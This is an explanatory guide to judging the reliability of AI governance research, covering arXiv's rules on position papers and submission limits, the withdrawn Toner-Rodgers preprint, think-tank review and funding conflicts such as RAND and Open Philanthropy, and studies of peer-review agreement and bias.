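Researchers have compared preprints with the journal articles they became, mostly in biomedicine. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley et al., 2022) covers preprints that journals had published by the end of April 2020. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of papers about COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others, but most of these changes didn't alter the main message. *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints vs Peer-reviewed Journal Articles* (Janda et al., 2022) compares 547 clinical preprints with their journal versions. The main numerical results agreed in 81.1% of pairs and the interpretation in 96.2%.

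These results are reassuring about preprints that go on to be published, but they leave out the ones that journals rejected or authors abandoned, which are probably worse on average. The results also can't show whether a paper stayed the same because it was right or because the referees missed its mistakes.

The findings carry over best to AI governance papers that resemble clinical studies, such as surveys or counts of public comments, where a reader can compare numbers between versions. They provide very little evidence about legal arguments and policy recommendations. A referee of such a paper might ask for a reply to a serious objection without asking for a different conclusion, or might reject the premise entirely. Many of these papers also never go to a journal, so they have no published version to compare with the preprint.

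### The rule on review articles and position papers

arXiv's rule of 31 October 2025 applies to two kinds of computer science paper: review articles (or surveys), which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view. Under *Attention Authors*, the announcement, a journal or conference must have accepted the paper and completed its review. Authors have to send documentation of this, and without it arXiv will probably reject the paper, as 404 Media reports. A paper that is still with referees doesn't qualify.

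arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. It described the change as stricter enforcement, because neither type had ever been on its list of accepted content. Moderators had let some through at their discretion.

The rule covers all of computer science, including Computers and Society, the category where much AI governance work belongs. Ordinary research papers on the social effects of technology are exempt, according to The Decoder. An analysis of how companies comment on proposed regulations should therefore get in without peer review, while an essay calling for strict liability should need it. Whether a paper that combines the two needs peer review depends on how the moderator reads it.

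*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) estimates how many papers the rule would affect. Elazar and Antoniak had an AI model sort computer science papers by title and abstract, and it labelled 49.2% of those in Computers and Society as reviews or position papers. The next highest category, Software Engineering, had 23.4%, and Computer Vision had 2.4%. They warn that Computers and Society could lose half its papers. The true loss should be smaller, because some of those papers had already passed peer review and others can still be posted once they pass.

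They also tested arXiv's reason for the rule. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated that AI had generated 21.4% of computer science reviews and position papers and 14.0% of other papers. So arXiv was right that the problem is more common in reviews. But because there are many more ordinary papers, AI-generated ones outnumber AI-generated reviews almost six to one, and the rule doesn't apply to them. These estimates measure whether AI wrote the text, which is a poor guide to a paper's quality.

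Another objection is that moderators can't apply the distinction fairly. Elazar and Antoniak argue that the distinction reflects a preference for quantitative work that not every part of computer science shares. In their test, two annotators agreed closely on which of 200 papers were reviews, but half the papers had been picked for words like "survey" and half for words like "dataset", so most were probably easy cases. Moderators would likely agree less often about a paper that interprets a statute, reviews the technical evidence and then recommends a rule.

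The rule probably hurts early-career authors the most. A doctoral student applying for jobs may have to wait up to two years for a journal's decision before putting a position paper on arXiv, while a well-known professor can post it on a personal website and still find readers. The student may also struggle to find an endorser. But the old practice also favored some authors, since moderators, according to 404 Media, had tended to accept review articles from researchers they knew of. The new rule at least requires the same proof from everyone.

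Under the rule, a position paper that arXiv's computer science section accepted after October 2025 should have passed peer review, but an experimental paper listed next to it may not have. Looking up the journal or conference is still worthwhile, because a moderator may have mistaken a position paper for ordinary research. For older papers, the listing alone is not evidence of peer review.

### Where else a position paper can go

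Authors could try another arXiv category, but moderators can move a paper to the category they think fits, and arXiv has said other fields may adopt the same rule. In every field, arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* also exclude opinion pieces, workshop summaries and proposals for future research. Excluding research proposals is awkward for AI governance, where research agendas are common.

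SSRN is the obvious alternative for lawyers, but *What are SSRN's submission guidelines?* asks for "rigorous methodology and original findings" and says SSRN typically refuses proposed frameworks, which are among the most common products of AI governance research. SSRN doesn't explain rejections or hear appeals, so an author may never learn whether the format or the content was the problem. SocArXiv is more welcoming, since its *Moderation Policy* explicitly includes essays and critiques. Some universities also run repositories for their own members, such as the Stanford Digital Repository, which gives each paper a permanent identifier.

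| Server | Takes position papers without peer review? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, computer science | No | Proof of acceptance after peer review |
| SSRN | Sometimes | Typically refuses frameworks; a think tank's staff must sign as individuals |
| SocArXiv | Yes | The paper must be scholarly and engage with research |
| University repository | Often | Usually open only to the university's own authors |

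A position paper's absence from arXiv is no reason to distrust it. The author may have chosen SocArXiv because arXiv would not accept the paper.

### Two submissions a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets that month. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small group of authors was submitting many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks.

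The limit counts rejected submissions but not papers that a co-author submits, as theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, noted. The physics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. An AI governance institute could do the same, although one where a single employee uploads everything would need to have others upload papers too. Few people in the field write more than two papers a month on their own.

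So far the limit hasn't reduced total submissions. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, about 4% more than in September. One month is too short to judge the policy, and submissions might have risen faster without it. But moderators still have about twice as many papers to screen as two years ago, so the new rules may not have made each check more thorough.

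### The Toner-Rodgers preprint

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation" on arXiv. The paper reported that researchers at a materials science laboratory became much more productive and made more discoveries after adopting an AI tool, but enjoyed their work less. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered it, and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu called it "fantastic", according to Futurism. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

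On 16 May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or in the truth of the research. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) doesn't explain what was wrong, because student privacy law prevents the university from disclosing the outcome of its review.

Moderation was unlikely to catch this. The paper was on topic and looked professional, and its author had an MIT email address, which was enough under the rules of the time to let him submit. The endorsement rule would probably not have stopped him either, since an established economist could have vouched for him in good faith. Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor, whom the paper thanks in a footnote, were about as well qualified as any economist to assess it, and both had praised it.

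The Wall Street Journal reported that in January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked the two economists how the AI tool worked and how a laboratory he hadn't heard of had achieved such gains. They couldn't resolve his concerns and took the matter to MIT, which reviewed it confidentially in early February.

The public heard nothing for over three months. During that time, the Congressional Research Service (27 March) and the European Central Bank (1 April) each published a report citing the paper. Their staff would have found no warning on the arXiv listing, even if they had read it carefully.

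MIT told Toner-Rodgers to request a withdrawal, and when he had not done so, it asked arXiv directly to mark the paper as withdrawn. It also wrote to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where he had submitted the paper. A withdrawal notice doesn't remove earlier citations, and people who read about the finding in a government report will see the notice only if they look up the preprint. arXiv also keeps the original text available after a withdrawal.

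An analyst who wanted to use the paper in March 2025 could have done what the computer scientist did and asked a materials scientist whether the results were plausible. The analyst could also have asked Toner-Rodgers for the data or for a contact at the laboratory. If he had refused both, the safest course would have been to leave the finding out.

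## Judging a think tank report by its internal review and its funding

A think tank publishes a report under its own name and usually employs the people who wrote it, whereas a preprint server doesn't vouch for the papers it posts. An error would embarrass the think tank, so it has a good reason to check the draft. But it also has a reason to publish, because it has spent money on the work and may owe the result to a funder.

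A report typically starts when researchers and a funder agree on a question. The researchers write a draft and revise it after someone reviews it, and then a manager or editor approves its release. On Think Tanks, a website about how such organisations work, describes an ideal review as mandatory and written. The organisation should decide in advance which products need a review, who chooses the reviewers and what criteria they apply.

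### What RAND promises

RAND is a large American nonprofit research organisation that works mainly for the US government. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) has six headings: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigour, transparency and legitimacy. Readers can check some of these in the finished report. Rigour requires recommendations to follow logically from the findings, and transparency requires the team to report its assumptions, data, methods, limitations and sources of support as clearly as feasible. Legitimacy covers independence and conflicts of interest, which are much harder to judge from outside.

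RAND applies the standards when a project starts, while it is under way and when there is a product to review. The early checks are an advantage over journal review because someone who reviews the plan can still get a survey question reworded, whereas a journal's referee normally sees only the finished study.

The standards don't specify who picks the reviewers, whether they must come from outside the project or who can block publication. In a profile on a university careers site, RAND says that experts inside and outside the organisation peer-review its research, which could mean that every report gets an outside reviewer or that only some do. RAND's *Research Integrity* promises a "robust and exacting quality-assurance process", which is no more specific. Readers can reasonably assume that somebody competent read a RAND report before its release. To find out whether an outside expert did,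 they can check the acknowledgements or ask the authors.

Some documents with RAND's name on them are not RAND reports. When RAND's president, Jason Matheny, testified to Congress in 2023, his written statement included a footnote saying that the opinions were his alone. RAND's website also lists work published elsewhere, such as *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (2024), under the label "Non-RAND". To learn how that study was reviewed, a reader has to find the original publisher.

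### Who picks the reviewers and who can block a report

Other research organisations give more detail. RTI Press is the publishing arm of RTI, an American research institute. Its *Information and Instructions for Reviewers* promises at least two formal reviews by experts from inside and outside the institute, and two editors also read every manuscript. An associate editor invites the reviewers, with instructions to recruit outsiders whenever possible, check for conflicts of interest, and reject a manuscript if revision is unlikely to fix it.

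RTI requires only one reviewer for a policy brief, who can be a colleague of the author. A busy official will probably read the brief and skip the full report, so the most influential document may have had the fewest reviewers.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give outside reviewers more authority. After the authors revise a draft, one or two external experts act as arbiters and evaluate the new version. The National Academies don't release a product to sponsors or the public until the review is complete, so a sponsor who dislikes the findings can't use an early copy to press for changes.

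The InterAcademy Council, an international body that science academies set up to advise governments, prints reviewers' names and affiliations in the report, with a disclaimer about their role, but removes their names from the comments that the authors see. This rule is sensible because it lets reviewers be frank and lets readers judge whether the right people were asked. The council's co-chairs have the final say on whether to recommend publication.

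The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), which advises the state's legislature, relies more on its own people for review. Board members, council members and selected senior fellows review all its work, and outside experts also review final reports. CCST keeps reviewers' names confidential until it publishes the study. A small AI governance institute may not be able to afford all these steps, but it can print its reviewers' names at no cost.

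### How internal review differs from peer review

A journal editor loses almost nothing by rejecting a manuscript, since there are usually plenty of others, but a think tank that blocks its own report has already paid for months of work and may have to explain to a funder why it has nothing to show for it. On Think Tanks includes among its usual criteria for reviewers whether the product matches what the contract or grant required. A manager can reasonably check this, but a report can meet every term of its contract and still be wrong.

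Colleagues may also go easy on each other, especially if the author will soon be reviewing their work. Think tanks rarely name their reviewers, so outsiders can't tell how much of a problem this is. A report that thanks "our reviewers" may have been read by leading experts or by the author's close colleagues. Journal referees are usually anonymous too, but readers at least know that an editor chose them for their independence.

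Outsiders don't see the studies a think tank shelves, so they can't tell whether a reviewer found a serious mistake or management disliked the result. Suppose an institute ran five studies of a proposed rule and released only the two that supported it. Both could be accurate, but readers would still get the wrong impression. Journals also reject unwelcome results, but researchers can then try another journal or post a preprint. A think tank employee may need the employer's permission to do either.

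### What internal review does well

Internal review can be finished in days, so a report can be ready before an agency stops taking comments. For urgent work, On Think Tanks suggests giving reviewers 24 hours to comment, after which the organisation assumes the text needs no editing. The drawback is that a reviewer who was away counts as having approved the report.

Think tanks can also find reviewers who know how policy gets made. A former regulator might notice that a recommendation gives a job to an agency with no legal power to do it, which an academic referee could easily miss.

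RAND also has its reputation to protect, because it depends on repeat business from the government and could lose future contracts over a bad mistake. This protects best against errors that a client or critic would notice, such as a wrong figure. It does much less to stop researchers from choosing a convenient question or leaving out an option that the client wouldn't like, unless outside experts criticize the report in detail after its release.

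### Company money and philanthropic money

RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 financial year. US federal agencies supplied about 71%, contributions and foundations about 19%, and the private sector 0.6%, so direct payments from technology companies can have been only a tiny part of RAND's income. The public disputes about AI policy have mostly been over philanthropists who made their fortunes in technology.

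A company that pays for research on AI rules has an interest in what those rules would cost it or its rivals. A philanthropist may have no profit at stake but care deeply about one kind of risk, and a large grant programme can make that risk the main subject of a young field. Both can also fund useful work that wouldn't otherwise happen. Companies know things about their own systems that outsiders don't, and RAND says philanthropic support lets it take on questions too big, complex or new for its clients.

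Philanthropic and commercial money often come from the same source. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of a senior White House science official. Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies at the time, so readers can't assume that a philanthropic donor has no commercial interest.

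### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Open Philanthropy is a foundation funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2023 it gave RAND about $16 million for work on emerging technology and the risks of advanced AI. According to Open Philanthropy, one gift of $5.5 million was for Matheny to spend at his discretion, and he put it towards a technology policy training programme and a research fund.

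In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government. In December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting it. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to research critical topics and share the results.

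Senator Ted Cruz raised the matter the following September in a letter to Matheny, posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024). Citing Politico, he wrote that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. He said the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress a few weeks before Biden signed it. He also noted that Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees the AI developer Anthropic. According to Cruz, RAND's spokesperson had described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some of the provisions.

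Both sides therefore accept that RAND helped with the order but disagree about how much. Cruz's evidence doesn't show that the money shaped RAND's advice. Whatever its funders wanted, the order would match the testimony if RAND had persuaded the White House or if officials had already agreed with RAND. Cruz also wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, though Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. He objects to RAND's connections and recommendations but doesn't identify a false finding in its research.

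The gifts continued after the dispute. Open Philanthropy lists two more from 2024, worth $7.5 million together. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million from May 2025, partly for a new centre on China.

There is a similar argument about Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all its funding at the time. Matheny, CSET's founding director, then worked in the Biden White House and hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Buchanan worked on limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Critics see a conflict of interest. Buchanan told the newspaper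 that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

As the Washington Examiner points out, donors often choose people who already agree with them. Buchanan might have held the same views without Open Philanthropy's money. But a donor can still affect a debate without asking anyone to change a sentence, by paying for many more researchers on one side of it.

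In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer profits from it personally, but as long as the charity keeps the shares, it will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

### What disclosure leaves out

RAND requires its researchers to disclose conflicts of interest, and it names the funders of its published research. Readers who know who funded a report can look more closely at the passages that affect the funder.

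RAND's general list of funders is less helpful. It includes those who provided at least $100,000, but not how much each gave or which reports the money supported. The name Open Philanthropy isn't on the October 2026 list because the foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The new name appears only in brackets after the National Philanthropic Trust, as the body that recommended a gift. The list also includes Fidelity Charitable and Vanguard Charitable, which pass on other people's donations, but RAND doesn't name those donors.

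A funding statement in the report itself is better, since it should identify who paid for that study, but it rarely reveals who suggested the question, whether the funder saw a draft or which companies the authors own shares in. If the money came from general donations, the statement may not name anyone. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* recommends independent funding streams as well as more transparency. A field that relies on disclosure alone will be more open about its conflicts of interest but will still have them.

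Disclosing funding can also lead people to reject sound work. Nearly every study in this field has a funder, and knowing who it is doesn't show whether the figures are right.

### The World Privacy Forum's study of 18 tools

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, examined "AI governance tools", the checklists, scoring systems, guides and software that governments and international bodies offer for assessing AI systems. It surveyed more than 30 items and found 18 that fully met its definition. Seven of the 18 (39%) mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that scholars have criticised.

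One of the three is the four-fifths rule, from US hiring guidelines published in 1978. It compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. That is below four-fifths, so investigators would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact on women.

The rule was only ever a rough first check. With ten applicants in each group, hiring five men and three women would fail it, although the difference could easily be chance. With thousands of applicants, a gap small enough to pass could still be evidence of discrimination. Programmers have built the 80% threshold into software that people use outside hiring and outside the United States. Users may not know where the number came from, or may assume that a system that passes is fair.

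The other two measures, SHAP and LIME, explain why an AI system produced a particular output. Both approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, which can give a misleading explanation. LIME also relies on random sampling, so running it twice on the same decision can produce different explanations.

Kaye and Dixon's appendix shows what each of the seven tools did to get on the list.

| Tool | Its use of the criticised measures |
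|---|---|
| Chile's bidding terms for AI projects | Mention LIME as a possible explanation method |
| Inter-American Development Bank's data science handbook | Covers the technique behind SHAP in a detailed workbook section |
| India's responsible AI principles | Mention SHAP and LIME |
| Singapore's Veritas method for financial firms | Refers to the four-fifths rule; a related document mentions SHAP and LIME but warns that they may introduce bias |
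| Singapore's AI Verify | Includes a software plug-in that runs SHAP |
| US Government Accountability Office's framework | Mentions the toolkit AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance |
| OECD's catalogue of tools | Lists 15 entries that use the measures |

The degree of reliance varies widely. AI Verify runs SHAP, while the US framework doesn't even name the four-fifths rule. The framework is on the list because it mentions a toolkit with an algorithm that draws on a 2015 paper that uses the 80% threshold. A tool that warned its users against SHAP would count as much as one that required it.

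The study therefore supports the claim that 7 of 18 tools at least mention a criticised measure. VentureBeat reported that 38% "include 'faulty fixes'", which many readers would take to mean that 38% of AI governance tools are faulty, but the study doesn't show that. The headline of TechRadar's *AI governance is now an even bigger problem* went further, describing "most" tools as "limping along", though 7 of 18 is a minority.

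The percentage is also fragile. Kaye and Dixon chose a limited set of tools, so it may not hold for others, and adding one tool to the seven or removing one would change it by almost six points. They reviewed documents and scholarly criticism but didn't test whether any tool had misjudged a real AI system. They also counted only three measures, so tools with other flaws don't appear in the total. Their research ended in October 2023, and some of the tools will have changed since. The World Privacy Forum has published follow-up work on Canada and Chile.

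The report's front matter is better than most because it names four reviewers and their affiliations, including a law professor and a company's head of responsible AI. Another reviewer, Cristina Pombo Rivera, coordinates the Inter-American Development Bank programme whose handbook is one of the seven on the report's list. She was well placed to correct mistakes about the handbook but also had an interest in getting it removed from the list, though it stayed. Kaye and Dixon had interviewed her and one other reviewer as sources, so both were reviewing a report based partly on their own views.

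A fourth reviewer, Abhishek Gupta, founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which had given Kaye a research internship. The institute also hosts a favourable summary of the report, which readers shouldn't count as an independent endorsement. Both authors belong to the OECD's network of AI experts, and their list includes the OECD's catalogue. None of this undermines the findings, and readers can take it into account because Kaye and Dixon disclosed it. The report was proofread less carefully, and two typesetting codes remain in the headings of the web version.

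### What to look for in a report

In the front matter:

- Is it a full report, a brief, a commentary or testimony? Shorter formats often get less review, and the organisation may not stand behind the opinions.
- Does it name its reviewers, and do any of them work outside the organisation? Check whether they were also sources, or have a stake in the subject.
- Does the organisation publish rules on who picks reviewers and who can block a report?
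- Who paid for this report in particular? If it only credits general support, look up the organisation's largest donors.
- Could the funder see a draft or ask for changes? Few reports mention this, so it is worth emailing the authors.
- What other posts, board seats and investments do the authors have?

In the methods:

- When did the research stop? The publication date can be months later.
- How did the authors choose their cases, and how many did they leave out?
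- What exactly did they count? The definition behind a striking percentage may be in an appendix.
- Did they test anything themselves, or rely on documents and interviews?
- Which findings does each recommendation depend on, and would it survive if one of them were wrong?

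## Deciding how much weight the label "peer reviewed" deserves

Critics of law reviews, preprint servers and think tanks usually compare them with peer-reviewed journals, and so assume that the journals' reviewers do their job well. Researchers have tested whether reviewers agree with each other, notice mistakes and treat unknown authors fairly. Most of this research comes from medicine, psychology and machine learning, so someone judging a paper on AI law or policy has to work out how much of it applies.

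### How often two reviewers agree

Raw agreement rates are misleading because two reviewers who each reject nine in ten manuscripts at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17, meaning that agreement between reviewers was about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect. In studies that measured how closely reviewers' scores matched, the average reliability was 0.34, meaning that roughly a third of the variation in scores came from differences between manuscripts that reviewers agreed on. These figures may be too high, because studies of fewer manuscripts tended to report more agreement, which suggests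 that small studies that found low agreement often went unpublished.

More reviewers would make the average score more reliable. If one reviewer's scores have reliability r, the average of k reviewers' scores has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). When r is 0.34, the average has a reliability of 0.51 with two reviewers and 0.61 with three. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.75 as the common threshold for good reliability. Passing it would take six reviewers, and few journals ask that many people to read a manuscript.

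*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that reviewers agree more than Cohen's kappa suggests. Using a different version of the statistic, it finds substantial agreement about which papers to accept, though not about which to reject. The argument has some merit, because kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, if nearly all the verdicts are the same. But the evidence comes from a single German journal.

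Reviewers also agree less often on the questions that matter most to someone relying on a paper's findings. In *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals, reviewers answered set questions about 107 manuscripts. They agreed at least partly about flow and structure for 72% of the manuscripts, but the figure was only 53% for whether the data supported the conclusions and 52% for whether the statistics were appropriate.

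### The NeurIPS experiments

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers picked about 10% of submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees of reviewers and area chairs (who oversee the reviewers and recommend a decision). In 2021 the committees didn't know that anyone else was judging the same paper.

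Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment and analyse it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Average acceptance rate | 26.2% | 22.7% |
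| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If each committee accepted papers at random at a rate a, the probability that the first accepted a paper and the second rejected it would be a(1 − a). The reverse is equally likely, so they would disagree by chance on a share 2a(1 − a) of the papers. For 2021, that is 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 0.351. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, or 1 − 0.230/0.351, which is about 0.34.

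The two committees disagreed about a third less than they would have if they had decided at random. This is better than the 0.17 for individual reviewers, as expected, because each committee combined several opinions and discussed them. Still, about half of the accepted papers got in partly because of which committee reviewed them. If decisions had been random, the other committee would have rejected 77% of them.

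The 2021 figures slightly overstate how often the committees agreed. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the reviews, and the 23.0% disagreement rate counts each of those as an agreement. Without them, the disagreement rate rises to 26.6% and kappa falls to 0.31.

A more selective conference would probably be more arbitrary. The two 2021 committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three were on both lists. This matters to readers who treat an award or featured talk as a sign that a paper is especially reliable.

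Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and their supervisors about the split decisions and got feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, they said the paper was borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some splits were more worrying because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or close prior work that the other had missed.

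Reviewers seem better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 NeurIPS submissions with the papers' citations seven years later. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak but significant one among the rejected papers they could trace (0.22).

### Has agreement got worse?

The two NeurIPS experiments remain the only direct measurements of how often two review committees disagree about the same papers, according to Huang (2026) in *The Review Lottery*. Huang uses public review scores to estimate the rate at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. For 2017 to 2025, Huang estimates that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend. The method underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, so the true rate may be somewhat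 higher.

*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) is more pessimistic. It models first-round scores, which reviewers gave before seeing the authors' replies. The number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 for the 2023 conference to 40,458 for 2027, and the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper fell from 0.27 to 0.19. If the conference accepted the top 32% of papers by first-round score and then repeated the process with new reviewers, 56% of the accepted papers would be accepted again in 2023, but only 47% in 2027. Random selection would accept 32% of them again.

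The two analyses are compatible, because Huang used final scores, and Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final scores up to 2025. Reviewers see each other's opinions before giving a final score, and many who started low move up. This brings the scores within a committee closer together without necessarily making them more accurate. In the 2021 experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely changed after discussion, from 0.575 to 0.586.

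The ICLR model also gives a rough idea of how informative an acceptance is. With no other information, the chance that a submission is among the best 32% is 32%. In the 2027 simulation, the chance is 58.5% for accepted submissions and about 20% for rejected ones. Acceptance is therefore useful evidence, but it shouldn't settle a policy question. "Best" here only means what many reviewers would prefer on average, and they could all share the same mistaken assumption.

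The 2027 results warrant some caution because they come from an early snapshot of the scores and because Arbuzov and colleagues are promoting their own replacement for the current system. They also attribute most of the drop between 2026 and 2027 to fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale, and the organisers could reverse both changes.

### Mistakes planted on purpose

Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that they find errors, since two people can miss the same one. Medical researchers have tested whether reviewers find errors by putting known mistakes into papers and counting how many the reviewers noticed.

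Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to how many weaknesses they found.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with similar results. In it, 607 reviewers for the BMJ were sent three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in the methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

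A journal normally has more than one reviewer, so it will catch more errors than this. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, together they would find about 5.7 of the nine. In practice they would find fewer, because some errors are easier to see and several reviewers will report the same ones. In all three papers, reviewers most often noticed a bias in how the study assigned patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend rejection spotted it.

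Training peer reviewers helped only a little. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* is a systematic review of ten trials, only one of which measured error detection. In that trial, trained reviewers caught 3.25 out of nine errors and untrained reviewers caught 2.7. According to ASAPbio's summary of the BMJ training trial, there was no sign of a benefit six months later.

A published paper can easily contain a serious error that every reviewer missed. Reviewers don't reliably check references either. The blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* cites an analysis that found at least 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers with a made-up reference.

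These trials may underestimate how well reviewers normally perform. A reviewer who finds two fatal flaws has enough to recommend rejection and may not bother to list six more. In the BMJ trial, reviewers who recommended rejection did find more errors than those who didn't. But this doesn't explain the reviewers who missed the flaws and would have let the paper through.

### A laureate's name and a novice's

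Law reviews have a reputation for letterhead bias, but peer reviewers can favour well-known authors too. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest test. It used a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel economics prize in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal editor sent 3,299 invitations to review the paper, and the researchers varied which author's name people saw.

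In the main comparison, nobody saw an author's name until they had agreed to review, which kept Smith's admirers from volunteering in greater numbers. All 313 reports in this part of the experiment were on the same text.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, the laureate | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua, the novice | 65.4% | 9.9% |

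Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper higher on whether its information was new and whether its data supported its conclusions, both of which they could have judged from the text. A reviewer could argue that trusting a laureate is reasonable on points that are hard to check, which might justify a slightly more generous verdict, but that argument applies less well to these two ratings.

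The experiment involved only one paper and one very famous man, so the gap between an ordinary professor and a doctoral student is probably much smaller. The penalty for being unknown is less certain than the bonus for being famous. When the invitation named Inoua, the reviewers who accepted were more lenient, and the difference from anonymous review was no longer statistically significant.

Other tests mostly give similar results. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes a 1982 study by Peters and Ceci, who resubmitted 12 published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, replacing the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented, obscure ones. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article, while nine articles went through review again and the journals rejected eight. Some of those rejections could be bad luck, given how often committees disagree,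 but eight out of nine is a lot. Reviewers at a 2017 conference also favoured famous authors and institutions when they could see who had written a paper, but *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found little sign of such bias in how researchers judge abstracts.

Huber and colleagues conclude that journals should at least hide authors' names. This would be difficult for AI governance journals because so many authors post a preprint or present a draft first, and a reviewer who has already seen an argument on SSRN or at a workshop knows whose it is. Huber's team had to keep their own paper off the internet until they had collected the reviews.

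### The case for peer review

Defenders of peer review reasonably respond to the evidence on agreement by pointing out that editors often choose reviewers because they know different things. A specialist in liability law and a machine learning engineer should notice different problems in a paper on strict liability for AI developers. If they always agreed, one of them would be redundant. Bornmann and colleagues quote Langfeldt, who studies peer review, as arguing that low agreement may be a sign of a highly competent panel.

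Recent evidence supports part of this. Hesselberg and colleagues examined 134,991 reviews of applications to four Norwegian research funders. Specialists disagreed slightly more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Only 3.1% of the disagreement came from some reviewers being consistently further from their colleagues' scores than others. Most of the disagreement was specific to the application or unexplained by the data, so replacing a few eccentric reviewers would change very little.

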